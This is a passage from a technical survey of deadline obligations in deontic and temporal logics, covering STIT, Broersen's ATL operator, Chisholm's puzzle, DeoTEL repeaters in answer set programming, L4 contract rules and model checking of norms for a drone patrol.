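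We get the expected duty by comparing *strategies*, which specify what the agent does at every moment. The customer can pay on Monday, wait and then pay on Tuesday, or wait and then not pay. With the original values, the two strategies that include payment are equally good, so on Monday the customer ought to follow a strategy that leads to payment by Tuesday, but may choose the day. This requires the values to reflect only compliance. If the three strategies had the values 1, 2 and 0, paying on Tuesday would be the single best strategy, and the customer would have a duty *not* to pay on Monday.

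Valuing histories only by compliance is a problem after a missed deadline, because every remaining history then has value 0. No strategy is better than another, so the customer has no duty to pay late or to do anything else. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) also argues that two-valued utilities can be problematic once STIT includes time. Its logic marks some of each agent's choices as ideal instead of using numbers.

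The logic still can't express the customer's duty on Monday as an obligation to have paid by Tuesday. In its models, the histories in a choice are either all ideal or all non-ideal. If waiting is ideal on Monday, then the history in which the customer waits and never pays is also ideal from Monday's standpoint, so it is false on Monday that the customer ought to have paid by Tuesday. If waiting is not ideal, the customer must pay on Monday. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) faces the same dilemma, because its obligations only specify which of an agent's present actions are allowed.

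There is a way around it in Rong and Ding's language. With p for making the payment, one can write

□([a]p ∨ X O_a[a]p).

On Monday it is settled that the customer either pays now or will have a duty on Tuesday to pay at once. This description is correct, but it is a prediction of a later duty. It also needs another "next" operator for every day before the deadline.

### Deadlines in temporal STIT

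There are few treatments of deadlines in temporal STIT. Lorini (2013), in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*, comes closest with a definition of commitment. Agent i has a commitment to agent j to ensure φ if

□(¬F[i]φ → G v) ∧ ¬[i]φ,

where v means that i is not fulfilling the commitment to j. In his example, a member of a programme committee has agreed to review some articles for the chair. On every history in which the reviewer never writes the reviews, v is true from now on, and the reviewer is not writing them now.

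This commitment has no deadline, so the reviewer can postpone it indefinitely. On a history without reviews, v is true from the first day, long before anyone could know. Lorini can allow this because in his models v may be true on one history and false on another at the same moment. Boudou and Lorini require basic propositions to have the same truth value on all histories through a moment, so a reviewer who could still postpone forever would count as in breach today and on every later day until the reviews were written. A deadline solves this problem. When d arrives, it is settled whether the reviewer has acted, so v can mark a breach then.

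Lorini postpones obligations with deadlines to future work, but he sketches a definition: agent j will be wronged by i if i does not see to it that φ before the deadline. In the notation used here, this is roughly

□((d → Viol(a)) W [a]p).

Lorini's deadline obligation is the CTL definition of O(p ≤ d) with histories as branches and "a sees to it that p" in place of p. Because he uses the plain operator [a], somebody else can fulfil the duty by making p settled. For the same reason, somebody else can end a commitment as he defines it. If φ means that the articles have reviews, a colleague who writes the reviews ends the first reviewer's commitment, whatever the chair thinks.

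Later papers supply other parts of a deadline operator. Van Berkel and Lyon's logic has obligations and time but no "until". Boudou and Lorini's has "until" but no obligations, though one could add a violation constant. Rong and Ding's has both, and they say that any normative requirement with a deadline needs temporal operators. For fixed dates they suggest repeating "next". Their example with "until" is a borrower who must pay interest every year until repaying the loan. They write this as U(q, O_a[a]p), but by their own definition of "until" it should be O_a[a]p U q, where q means that the borrower repays the loan. None of these papers works out a deadline operator and its properties in STIT.

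### Broersen's strategic operator

Broersen had already worked out an obligation of this kind in ATL, which is closely related to STIT. In an ATL model, each agent has a set of choices at every state, and the choices of all the agents together determine the next state. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩η is true if group A has a strategy that makes η true whatever the other agents do. According to EASSS, "group A can ensure φ U ψ" in ATL corresponds to the STIT statement that A has a strategy by which it sees to it that φ U ψ.

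Broersen's operator has the penalty v as an explicit argument:

O_A(p ≤ d : v) := ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩((¬p ∧ ¬d) U (d ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬v)).

Group A has the duty if it has no strategy that guarantees reaching the first d-moment without p and without the penalty. The formula above matches the truth condition Broersen states, but the formula he prints is slightly different and gives the wrong result when the deadline is now. His "until" requires d to come strictly later, so his formula makes the duty true even if d is true now and there is neither p nor a penalty.

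The penalty for missing a deadline can be a new obligation on the agent, though Broersen does not explore this.

The operator differs from its CTL predecessor when other agents affect what happens. Suppose a driver must signal (p) before turning (d), and let v mean that the driver gets a fine. A police officer may or may not be watching. On some courses of events the driver turns without signalling and gets no fine, so there is no duty to signal under the CTL definition. There is one under Broersen's, because a driver who turns without signalling cannot be sure of escaping the fine. This seems better, since people have to signal on empty roads too. But ATL has no probabilities, so even a one-in-a-million chance of an officer watching would be enough to create the duty. Broersen avoids this issue in his version of the example by taking v to be vulnerability to a fine.

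The same feature produces false duties when an agent has no control over d. If other people can prevent d forever, A has no strategy that guarantees d, and so none that guarantees reaching d without p and without the penalty. A then has a duty to achieve every p before d, which Broersen calls rather counterintuitive.

### When d is a real deadline

The driver could also comply by never turning, so Broersen calls such duties "temporal order obligations" and reserves "deadline" for a condition that the agent cannot put off forever. In a real deadline obligation, A has no strategy for G ¬d. Broersen warns that this differs from having no strategy for F d, which produces the false duties above. For example, nobody can prevent the thirtieth of the month from coming, and an agent needs no special power to reach it.

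A deadline that falls exactly n steps from now satisfies

D(d, n) := ¬d ∧ AX ¬d ∧ … ∧ AXⁿ⁻¹ ¬d ∧ AXⁿ(d ∧ AX AG ¬d),

where AXⁿ stands for n repetitions of AX. On every course of events, d is true after n steps and at no other moment. Broersen's own version lacks the AX before AG ¬d. Since his "always" includes the present, it requires d to be true and false at the same moment, so no model satisfies it.

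Combining O_A(p ≤ d : v) with D(d, n) gives a real deadline obligation. The combination also restores the inference from "before the landlord visits" to "before the landlord visits on a rainy day". Broersen's operator alone loses this inference because only the first visit carries a penalty, but if there is only one visit, a rainy visit must be the first.

### Being able to comply and being able not to

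Broersen adds two conditions about ability. "Ought implies can" requires A to have a strategy for complying:

O_A(p ≤ d : v) ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(¬d U p).

(Broersen's own "until" counts its end point here, so a customer who could pay only on the last day would count as unable to comply.)

This condition suits Broersen's purpose, which is to model an agent planning what to do, because planning to do the impossible is pointless. It is less suitable for judging what somebody has done. The borrower who burns a library book on day 5 can no longer return it, and so no longer has a duty to return it. The penalty still comes on day 21, but by then the model contains no obligation that explains it.

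The other condition is "ought implies can avoid". It gives the *deliberate* version of the operator:

Oᵈˡ_A(p ≤ d : v) := O_A(p ≤ d : v) ∧ ¬O_A(p ≤ d : ⊥).

Since ⊥ is never true, the second half means that A has a strategy that guarantees reaching d without p. This removes duties to bring about what is certain to happen anyway, such as the sun rising before Friday. It also removes the false duties that arise when other people can prevent d.

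But it removes some ordinary duties too, because the agent must be able to *guarantee* failure. For example, somebody who must finish work before dinner has no deliberate duty to do so if the cook might never serve dinner, because they cannot guarantee that dinner will come before the work is done. Carla's duty also disappears, however severe the penalty, because she cannot guarantee that the introduction will be missing on Friday when David could write it. If p instead means that *Carla* has written an introduction, failure is up to her and the duty returns. So even in a logic of strategies, the modeller has to specify the agent in p.

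### Chisholm's neighbours

Broersen applies the deliberate operator to Chisholm's puzzle, which consists of four sentences: a man ought to go and help his neighbours; he ought to tell them he is coming if he goes; he ought not to tell them if he doesn't go; and he does not go. He reads all four as true now and about the future, and wants to derive that the man ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming.

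Let "late" be the moment when it becomes too late to help, and let N be A(¬help U (late ∧ ¬help)), which means that on every course of events it becomes too late without the man having helped. Leaving out the subscript for the man, the sentences become:

1. Oᵈˡ(help ≤ late : v1) ∧ D(late, n)
2. Oᵈˡ(tell ≤ help : v2)
3. N → Oᵈˡ(late ≤ tell : v3)
4. N

Sentence 3 contains a maintenance obligation, expressed through its dual as described earlier. The man must refrain from telling until it is too late, so "late" must come no later than the first telling.

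Broersen chains sentences 1 and 2 to derive a duty to tell before it is too late, Oᵈˡ(tell ≤ late : v1 ∨ v2). Sentences 3 and 4 give a duty not to tell before then, with penalty v3. These duties conflict without being inconsistent, so the man has to choose between them. Since he is not going to help, v1 will occur whether or not he tells, so telling gains him nothing. Not telling avoids v3, so he ought not to tell.

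This solution is attractive because it shows which of the conflicting duties should affect the man's decision. Its weak point is how it represents sentence 4. Chisholm wrote that the man does not go, whereas N means that he *cannot* help in time. Broersen acknowledges that this would contradict sentence 1 if we added "ought implies can", and suggests that representing the man's intention not to go would be better.

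The four sentences are also consistent only if the man can help *after* it is too late, which is odd. Because sentence 2 is deliberate, he must have a strategy that guarantees he helps without having told, and sentence 4 excludes helping until it is too late.

STIT can express "he will not go" more faithfully, because the statement can be true on the actual history without being settled. But in van Berkel and Lyon's logic, as in Rong and Ding's, an agent has the same duties on all histories through a moment. So if the man has a duty not to tell because he will not go, he also has that duty on the histories in which he does go. To avoid this, the duty itself would have to be conditional on his not going. Broersen mentions such a conditional operator for sentence 3 but does not develop it.

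### Do deliberate duties chain?

Broersen states the chaining principle without proof and calls it crucial to his discussion of the puzzle:

Oᵈˡ_A(p ≤ d : v) ∧ Oᵈˡ_A(d ≤ e : w) → Oᵈˡ_A(p ≤ e : v ∨ w).

Chaining fails for the CTL operator in a tree with a single course of events. That tree is not a counterexample here, because a deliberate duty requires an alternative, but adding a second course of events makes it one. The new example omits sentences 3 and 4, and the man is its only agent and has two options.

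| Day | He goes without telling | He stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – |
| 1 | help, v2 | – |
| 2 | late | late, v1 |

Nothing relevant happens after day 2, and he never tells. He has a deliberate duty to help before it is too late, because he can stay at home, which leads to v1. He also has a deliberate duty to tell before helping, because he can go without telling, which leads to v2. But he has no duty to tell before it is too late under penalty v1 ∨ v2, because if he goes without telling, he reaches day 2 with neither penalty true. The principle is therefore invalid. Adding a third option, in which he tells and helps on day 1, does not change this result.

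The failure depends on v2 being over by day 2. If there is only one agent and penalties stay true once they become true, the principle holds for the plain operator O, by the same argument as for the CTL operator.

The inference still does not hold in general for the deliberate obligation. Suppose the man can either go and tell the neighbours afterwards, or tell them and stay at home, in either case before the deadline. With lasting penalties, both premises are true. But he tells them in time whatever he does, so he has no deliberate obligation to tell them.

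With several agents, even the plain version fails, whether or not penalties last. Suppose the man in the table has a third option, which is to leave the decision to a friend. The friend either drives him to the neighbours unannounced or does not turn up, and neither outcome brings a penalty. By taking this option, the man guarantees neither that he helps nor that he fails to help, so both original duties remain. But he does guarantee that it becomes too late without him telling anyone and without a penalty, so he has no duty to tell before then.

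Broersen's solution to the puzzle still works, because sentence 4 makes the principle unnecessary. Suppose the man had a strategy to reach "late" without telling and without v1 or v2. By sentence 4 he would also reach "late" without helping, so he would avoid v1 after not helping, which contradicts sentence 1. He therefore has a plain duty to tell. This duty is deliberate because by sentence 2 he has a strategy to help without having told, and by sentence 4 he can carry it out only after it is too late.

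The first part of this argument applies equally to telling and to getting a haircut, which the man also has a duty to do before it is too late. Broersen is right to set the duty to tell aside as irrelevant, but in his model that duty is only a side effect of a penalty that the man cannot be sure of avoiding. Chaining would be useful to a man who has not yet decided whether to go, but the table shows that it can fail for him.

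## Writing deadline obligations that a program can run

A formula such as A((d → Viol) W p) is true or false of a whole tree of possible events, but a program that sends reminders or charges late fees processes only one course of events, a step at a time. The program has to keep a record of each duty and update it when something happens.

### The life of a duty

Seven states are enough for both the invoice and the wedding cake.

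| State | Event that leads to it | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet triggered | – | in force |
| In force | the trigger occurs, e.g. the invoice arrives | any state below except "fulfilled late" |
| Fulfilled | p comes about by the deadline | – |
| Violated and still owed | the deadline passes without p, and the duty persists | fulfilled late, cancelled |
| Fulfilled late | p comes about after the deadline | – |
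| Lapsed | the deadline passes without p, and the duty does not persist | – |
| Cancelled | the creditor waives the duty, or another norm removes it | – |

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk use two labels, one for duties in force and one for violations, which distinguish only four cases. If a duty has neither label, it may not have started, the customer may have paid on time, or the creditor may have waived the debt. A program that sends reminders does not need to tell these apart, since none of these customers should get one. A company that wants to know what share of its customers pay on time also needs a log of events.

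Systems also differ over what happens if p is already true when the trigger occurs. In Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's system, no duty arises, because there is nothing left to achieve. In DeoTEL, the logic of Soldà and colleagues, the duty begins and the agent fulfils it at the same moment.

### Two kinds of "not"

DeoTEL adds obligations to a temporal form of answer set programming (ASP). An ASP program is a list of rules, and a solver looks for *answer sets*, which are consistent sets of facts that satisfy the rules and contain only facts the rules support. In *deolingo*, Cabalar and Moar give the example of a lamp that is on if the power is on and there is no evidence that the bulb is broken. If we add the fact that the bulb is broken, the program no longer implies that the lamp is on.

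ASP has two negations. "not p" means the program has no evidence for p, whereas ∼p means it has evidence that p is false. In DeoTEL, an agent violates a duty when O p and ∼p are both true, so a missing record of payment is not yet a breach. Cabalar and Moar's system, also called deolingo, has separate expressions for an obligation that is violated, one that is "non-fulfilled" because the program lacks p, and one that is "undetermined" because the program has neither p nor ∼p.

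A designer who wants silence to count as failure can add the rule

not p → ∼p.

This is reasonable for a bank that records every payment into its own account, but less so for a traffic camera that was switched off for half the day.

### The repeater

A *repeater* is a special proposition, written here as Rep(α ; S), that imposes the formula α at every moment until one of the conditions in the set S is true. Two rules govern it, and both apply at every moment. The derivation rule is

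Rep(α ; S) → α,

and the propagation rule is

Rep(α ; S) ∧ not (some condition in S) ∧ not X ∼Rep(α ; S) → X Rep(α ; S).

The propagation rule carries the repeater forward by one step unless a stopping condition is true now or another rule cancels the repeater at the next moment. To cancel it, a rule derives ∼Rep(α ; S). (The paper uses a weak "next" here, which is trivially true at the end of a finite course of events.)

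For a maintenance obligation, α is simply O p:

Keep(p, d) := Rep(O p ; {d}).

This imposes O p every day up to and including the day on which d arrives, and each day without p is a separate violation. An invoice needs something else, because a customer who has not paid on day 12 has done nothing wrong. Soldà and colleagues therefore define an achievement obligation as

Ach(p, d) := Rep((p ∨ d) → O p ; {p, d}).

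While this repeater is in force, the program derives O p only on a day when p comes about or the deadline d arrives. Either event also stops the repeater, so O p appears at most once. On that day the agent either fulfils the duty or, if the program has ∼p, violates it. If d never arrives and the agent never achieves p, the repeater stays in force forever and the program never records a violation.

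Here, O p can be derived from p only if a repeater is already in force. This avoids the flaw in the CTL definition, under which doing something made it a duty. For example, a donor who gives €100 to a charity has not triggered a repeater, so the gift does not become an obligation.

The drawback is that O p is missing from the program on the days when it would be most useful for planning. A software agent that checks its obligations on day 12 will find no obligation to pay. It has to look for active repeaters instead and calculate the remaining time from their stopping conditions.

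### Reporting before the negative test

Soldà and colleagues write the reporting duty from their pandemic rules as

positive ∧ quarantine → Ach(p, d).

Here p means that the person reports and d that the person tests negative. Another rule cancels the duty if the lockdown ends:

lockdown-ends → ∼Ach(p, d).

Suppose three people test positive on day 0, stay in quarantine, and test negative on day 3. Anna reports on day 2. Ben and Carla never report, but the lockdown ends on day 1 in Carla's case.

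| Day | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | duty in force | duty in force | duty in force |
| 1 | duty in force | duty in force | cancelled |
| 2 | O p and p: fulfilled | duty in force | – |
| 3 | – | O p and ∼p: violated | – |
| 4 | – | – | – |

Anna's report makes p true on day 2. The derivation rule gives O p, and the propagation rule does not carry the repeater to day 3, so her negative test has no effect. For Ben, neither stopping condition is true until day 3. The test then produces O p, and we need the rule not p → ∼p to derive a violation from his silence. For Carla, the end of the lockdown produces ∼Ach(p, d) on day 1, which blocks propagation from day 0. When she tests negative, no repeater is left from which to derive O p, so she has violated nothing.

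On day 4, Ben no longer has a duty to report, because achievement obligations in DeoTEL always lapse at the deadline. A late report has no more effect than a report by somebody who was never ill.

The cancellation rule can produce a contradiction. If Dora tests positive in quarantine on the day the lockdown ends, the program derives both Ach(p, d) and ∼Ach(p, d), so it has no answer set. If one program handles the whole town, it then cannot draw conclusions about anybody. The program also fails if "lockdown-ends" stays true on later days and someone in quarantine tests positive on one of them. Adding the condition "not lockdown-ends" to the first rule prevents both failures.

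### Exceptions and conflicts

Unlike a cancellation, an exception allows the duty to return. Soldà and colleagues define a defeasible obligation, which gives O p unless ∼p is explicitly permitted. In their example, people may leave quarantine during an emergency until it is resolved. If an emergency begins on day 2 and ends on day 3, the permission overrides the duty on those two days. The repeater stays in force throughout, so the duty to stay in quarantine applies again on day 4.

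Exceptions work less well for achievement obligations. Suppose an emergency also permits people not to report. If the emergency ends before the negative test, it does not affect the duty. If it continues until the test, the program does not derive O p, and the test still stops the repeater. The duty then disappears without a violation, although many contracts would give the person more time.

Duties can also conflict. One of the pandemic rules forbids people to report being in quarantine while they are breaking it. If Ben is out of the house when he tests negative, and has not yet reported, he must report and must not report. In standard deontic logic this is a contradiction. DeoTEL allows it if the program has either p (Ben reports) or ∼p (he does not), since he has then violated one of the two duties. Otherwise, the program has no answer set.

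This is a sensible compromise, but the rule not p → ∼p undermines it. With that rule the program always has either p or ∼p, so it never rejects a conflict about p. A designer who wants a warning when two regulations conflict has to test for O p and O ∼p separately.

### Fines and late payment

A fine for breaking quarantine is a contrary-to-duty obligation:

O quarantine ∧ ∼quarantine → Ach(fine, month-end).

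Suppose Eva tests positive on day 0 and leaves the house on days 1, 2 and 3. If she waits until day 4 to pay, she pays only one fine, because all three violations make the same proposition, Ach(fine, month-end), true. If she pays on day 2, the payment ends that duty, but her outing on day 3 starts a new one and she has to pay again. She therefore pays more in total if she pays promptly. Indexing each fine by the day of the violation, similar to the unique identifiers that Dignum and colleagues proposed, would create a separate fine for each outing.

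The deadline also has odd effects. Someone who breaks quarantine on the last day of the month must pay the fine that day. Like any achievement obligation in DeoTEL, the duty to pay lapses at its deadline, so an offender who ignores it until the first of the next month owes nothing.

Soldà and colleagues do not define a duty that survives its deadline, but one can build it from another repeater:

Late(p) := Rep(p → O p ; {p}),

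Ach(p, d) ∧ d ∧ ∼p → Late(p).

Let p now mean that Eva pays the fine, and let d be the end of the month, on day 30. If she has not paid by then, there is a violation on day 30, and Late(p) comes into force. The program carries Late(p) forward without further violations. If she pays on day 33, the program derives O p, records that she has fulfilled the duty, and stops. Since Late(p) is true on that day, the program can distinguish this payment from one made on time. A pardon can cancel Late(p), just as the end of the lockdown cancels the duty to report.

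For a bank that charges by the day, one can replace Late(p) with Rep(O p ; {p}), which is Keep(p, p). The program then derives O p on every day from the deadline until payment, so Eva is in violation on days 30, 31 and 32.

### Why O does not apply to temporal formulas

It might seem simpler to write O in front of a temporal formula such as ¬d U p. Soldà and colleagues reject this mainly because of the entailed deadlines described earlier. The properties of their O give two further reasons. One is that O distributes over "or" and over "next":

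O(α ∨ β) ≡ O α ∨ O β,

O X α ≡ X O α.

A duty to pay today or tomorrow, O(p ∨ X p), is therefore equivalent to O p ∨ X O p. There is either a duty to pay today or a duty to pay tomorrow, and a solver will return an answer set for each. A customer who pays tomorrow and not today has violated a duty in one answer set and fulfilled a duty in the other. Similarly, O F p is equivalent to F O p, so the logic cannot distinguish a duty that the customer has now, to pay some day, from a duty to pay that the customer will have some day.

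Cancellation is the other reason. If O X p is true today, then O p is true tomorrow, whatever happens in between. The paper mentions an earlier ASP system that drops this implication so that duties can be cancelled. Repeaters let Soldà and colleagues keep the implication, because the program cancels the repeater rather than the obligation.

### The cost of running it

Deciding whether a DeoTEL theory has an answer set is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the length of the theory. The complexity is this high because the logic is expressive enough to encode planning problems in which an agent that does not fully know the initial state must find a sequence of actions that works.

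Soldà and colleagues also identify a restricted fragment for which the corresponding problem is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory. Rules in this fragment can refer to the present and the next moment, but they cannot derive a fact about the present from a fact about the future. The rules also cannot have "or" in their conclusions, and no proposition may support itself through a circle of rules. Programs in this fragment can be translated into LTL with only a polynomial increase in length. According to the paper, all its examples fit the fragment.

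The rule for late payment, Late(p), uses the condition d ∧ ∼p. If it used O p ∧ ∼p instead, Late(p) and O p would depend on each other. This circularity would not harm the program's meaning, but the restricted fragment does not allow it.

Soldà and colleagues left the implementation to future work and planned to use telingo, a solver for temporal ASP. Their paper gives the translation such a solver would need, but no running times. Deolingo handles the non-temporal part of the logic. It replaces O p with an ordinary proposition, adds a constraint for conflicts, and passes the result to an ASP solver. It can also explain in plain language how it derived an obligation. It now has an option for temporal reasoning with telingo, so a user could perhaps write out the repeater rules by hand, but there seems to be no ready-made implementation of repeaters. *Implementing Metric Temporal Answer Set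 Programming* (2026) addresses a different gap, which is that plain temporal ASP counts steps rather than clock time.

### Clock time

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk start from a sequence of states, each with a time that can be any non-negative real number. Each step to the next state either changes the facts or advances the clock, but not both. Several things can therefore happen one after another at the same clock time, so a duty can be met even if it allows no time. For example, a hotel employee may have a duty to have the door unlocked when a guest is at the entrance. The employee complies if the door opens before the clock next advances.

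The violation label appears only at the first state after the deadline, which may come long after it. If the program has states only for days 0, 7 and 14, and payment is due on day 10, the label for a missed payment appears on day 14. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk suggest limiting the gap between states to match how often the organisation checks for violations.

They also prove that their constraints determine exactly one labelling for each sequence of states, but the constraint that carries duties forward seems too weak to guarantee this. As printed, it requires only that a duty to achieve p remain a duty to achieve p, with no condition on the deadline, so a labelling could have a payment due on day 10 in one state and on day 500 in the next. They surely intended to carry forward the norm and its deadline as a pair, which solves the problem. They do not give an algorithm for computing the labels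 as time passes, leaving that to later work.

Practical systems often store the deadline as data. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) adds a start time and a deadline to each obligation in GUCON, a policy framework whose conditions are patterns in graph data. In one scenario, a doctor must sign a patient's diagnosis report within 12 hours of the patient's discharge from hospital. Either time may be undefined, but not both, so an obligation can have a start and no deadline. By Broersen's argument, nobody can violate such an obligation.

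When a program stores the deadline as a variable, people can also change it. *Time And Obligations*, the software company Noumena Digital's documentation for its contract language, describes a promissory note that moves to the state "breached" if the issuer has not paid by the deadline. The engine reschedules the breach if someone postpones the deadline, and the breach occurs at once if someone changes the deadline to a time in the past. But the page also states that the engine aborts a transaction that leaves a deadline in the past, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate breach.

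### When there is no next moment

The propagation rule for repeaters and the defeasible rules that end a duty at t + 1 both depend on a next moment. Dense time has no next moment, because there is always another moment between any two. Dignum and Kuiper found that obligations and actions are relatively easy to combine in discrete time, but that the same definitions do not solve the problems that appear in dense time. They switched to a branching, dense framework and could again define all their earlier types of deadline in it.

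Dense time also makes it harder to say when a breach begins. If the customer can pay on time up to and including midnight, there is a last moment to pay but no first late moment, because before every late moment there is an earlier one that is also late. If the customer must pay *before* midnight, midnight is the first late moment, but there is no last moment to pay. If time is counted in whole days, there is both a last day to pay and a first late day.

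A rule that starts a fine "at the first moment after the deadline" may never apply if the clock has no next time. One solution is to date the violation to the deadline itself, as the CTL definition does. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk use such a clock but avoid the problem because their sequence of states always has a next state.

### How "within 10 days" goes wrong by a day

Suppose an invoice arrives on day 0 and the customer must pay within 10 days. The last day to pay depends on how the program counts the 10 days.

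| Rule | Last day to pay |
|---|---|
| Pay before day 0 + 10 | 9 |
| Violation once the clock is past day 0 + 10 | 10 |
| The day of arrival counts as the first of the ten days | 9 |
| Payment takes one step and must start before d, with d true on day 10 | 9 |
| DeoTEL, with d for "today is day 10" | 10 |
| DeoTEL, with d for "the ten days are over" | 11 |

The rules in the top two rows come from Hindriks and van Riemsdijk. They describe a norm in words as requiring p before the time allowed has passed, but their formal constraint produces a violation only when the clock is past the deadline, so a payment made exactly at the deadline is still on time. The version in which payment takes one step follows Dignum and colleagues.

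The last row shows an easy mistake. If a programmer defines d as "the deadline has passed", d first becomes true on day 11. In DeoTEL, an agent who achieves p at the moment d becomes true has fulfilled the duty, so the customer gets an extra day.

If d means "today is day 10", the customer can pay on day 10, but the violation is also dated to day 10. If the program runs that morning and treats a missing payment record as a failure to pay, it will record a breach while the customer still has the afternoon to pay. It should run only after the day's payments are in, or wait until day 11, as the defeasible rules in effect do.

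Smaller units do not remove the ambiguity. If the invoice arrives at 3 p.m. and ten days means exactly 240 hours, a payment at 5 p.m. on day 10 is late, though it would be on time if counted in calendar days. The program must also specify which event starts the count. Kharraz and colleagues describe a customer who must collect goods within 7 days of receiving a notice and may return them within 30 days of delivery. A program that counts both periods from the date of the notice will shorten the time for returns.

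### Contracts in L4

L4 is a language for writing legal rules in a restricted form of English, which users enter in a spreadsheet. *Deontics and Time in Contracts* (Watt, Goodenough and Wong, 2023) gives it an operational semantics, a precise account of how a program executes its rules. Each rule names a party, an action and a deadline, and uses MUST, MAY or SHANT for an obligation, permission or prohibition. The deadline is either WITHIN a number of days or ON a particular day, counted from when the rule becomes active. An optional HENCE clause lists the rules that start if the party complies, and a LEST clause lists those that start if the party does not.

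One could write the invoice like this:

```
§ Pay invoice
PARTY Customer
MUST pay
WITHIN 30 DAY
LEST Pay with fee

§ Pay with fee
PARTY Customer
MUST pay with fee
WITHIN 14 DAY
LEST Pay with fee
```

While a contract is active, the program keeps a set of active rules, each with a timer. The set can change when a party acts or a day passes. An action removes the rules it satisfies and starts the rules in their HENCE clauses. The timers count down each day, and when a rule's timer runs out, the program starts the rules in its LEST clause. If an obligation has no LEST clause, missing it breaches the whole contract, and execution stops in a state that records who was responsible.

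Watt and colleagues apply this to a loan. The borrower may request the money within one day, and if there is no request, the contract simply ends. After a request, the lender must send the money within one day. That rule has no LEST clause, so a lender who does nothing breaches the contract. The borrower must repay the first half on the fifth day, and is not allowed to pay early. If the borrower misses that day, the lender may send a notice, which gives the borrower a second chance. After that, the borrower must repay everything outstanding within a day. (One sentence in the paper describes permissions without a LEST clause as leading to breach. It probably means prohibitions, since otherwise a borrower who never asked for the loan would be in breach.)

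In L4, every duty ends at its deadline, and anything still owed after that must be written in a LEST clause. The drafter therefore has to decide explicitly what a late customer owes. In the invoice above, the second rule restarts itself, so the debt continues for successive periods of 14 days. The grammar also requires every rule to have a deadline, so L4 cannot express the smoker's promise to stop some day.

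L4 handles some cases less well than DeoTEL. It cannot end other rules, so when the borrower has to repay the whole loan at once, the earlier duties replaced by this repayment may still be active. Watt and colleagues wanted to end them but ran into complications. They also had to change the original agreement, because L4 had no fixed dates. Their conference paper describes the timers only informally and leaves open whether WITHIN 1 DAY expires when the timer reaches zero or a day later.

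The program also has transitions only for actions that appear in an active rule for the party who performs them. If the customer's brother pays the invoice, his payment has no transition, and the customer's timer keeps running. Nor can the model represent a cake arriving after the wedding, unless a LEST clause provides for late delivery. If two active rules require the same party to perform the same action, doing it once removes both, which is again a problem for monthly rent. If one rule requires an action and another forbids the same party to perform it, the program keeps running, and the party satisfies one rule by violating the other.

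## Checking and training an agent against a deadline obligation

The programs described above record a breach when it happens. A designer would also like to know beforehand whether a system can break its duties, and what it will do if it has. A *model checker* is a program that takes a finite model of the system and a temporal formula, explores the model's states and works out whether the formula is true. For a duty to achieve p by d, three formulas are especially useful:

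- A(¬d W p): every future complies.
- E(¬d U p): at least one future complies. If the agent has to be able to comply whatever others do, the ATL formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(¬d U p) is the better test.
- AG(Viol → AX p): after any breach, p comes about at the next step.

In the four-state invoice example, only the first formula is false on day 29.

### Sanctions as a budget

The third formula requires a model in which the violations are already marked. *Reasoning about Normative Update* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2013) starts from a model of what the agents can physically do and uses a list of norms to mark the violations. A designer can then try several sets of norms on the same model.

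Each obligation has the form (cond, O(p), d, san). It comes into force when cond is true and stays in force until p or the deadline d occurs, even if cond stops being true. If d occurs before p, the sanction san becomes true at that moment, and the obligation ends in the next state unless cond triggers it again. Most sanctions work like fines, but one special sanction rules out every course of events in which it occurs, which makes the norm a hard constraint.

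Whether a state is a violation depends on how the system got there. Day 30 without a payment is a breach if an invoice has arrived, and perfectly in order otherwise. The definition therefore looks back with the operator S ("since"), where φ S ψ is true if ψ was true at some moment and φ has been true at every moment after it, including the present. A state violates the obligation if

d ∧ ¬p ∧ (((¬p ∧ ¬d) S (cond ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬d)) ∨ cond).

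The formula seems to be wrong as printed. It begins by requiring d to be true, but the part with "since" requires d to be false at the same moment. As a result, only a duty that begins exactly at its deadline could be violated. For example, an invoice that arrives on day 0 and is still unpaid on day 30 would bring no sanction. Evaluating the "since" part at the previous moment, which the language allows, would fix this.

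The logic CTLS adds a budget of sanctions to CTL. E≤Z F φ means that some course of events reaches φ and incurs no sanctions beyond those in Z, which can contain the same sanction several times. When Z is empty and φ describes a desirable state, the formula is true if the agent can reach that state without breaking any norm. When φ describes an undesirable state, the negated formula, ¬E≤Z F φ, is true if every course of events that reaches it incurs sanctions beyond those in Z. The budget covers the entire course of events, so sanctions incurred long after φ also count. A second logic, ATLS, does the same for groups of agents and their strategies.

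Accounting for the history makes checking harder. A plain CTL formula takes only polynomial time to check, but checking a CTLS formula against a set of norms is PSPACE-complete. In the proof, a course of events first assigns truth values to some variables and later has to use them. The norms punish any course that uses a value different from the one assigned, so they act as a memory that the model itself lacks. For several agents, Alechina and colleagues prove that polynomial space is enough. They also mention an algorithm that is exponential only in the sanction budget, which would be practical for questions about two or three fines, but they leave it out for lack of room in the paper.

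### A patrol at sea

*Collective Imperatives and Deadlines* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, 2015) checks a small but realistic set of norms for a coalition of drones, helicopters and boats that guards a restricted area. At least one member must monitor the area at all times. When an unauthorised boat appears, some member must intercept it within 3 time steps. If nobody does, some member must send a report to headquarters within 3 further steps. So headquarters may not hear of an intruder until about six steps after the coalition detected it.

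Their program gives each active duty a timer. At every step it removes the duties that somebody has fulfilled or that have expired, then looks for violations, then activates new duties. It may have to repeat this cycle, since a new duty can be violated as soon as it begins. Timers keep the model finite, which a clock that counts upwards for ever would not, but they are still expensive. With all the norms included, the checker needed the following on an ordinary desktop processor:

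| Coalition members | Unauthorised boats | Both deadlines | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 steps | 243,994 | 1 h 16 min |
| 3 | 2 | 3 steps | 870,165 | 25 h |
| 3 | 2 | 1 step | 75,245 | 16 min |

Shortening the deadlines from three steps to one made the check over ninety times faster. Each pending duty has its own timer, and the checker has to treat two situations as different if any timer differs.

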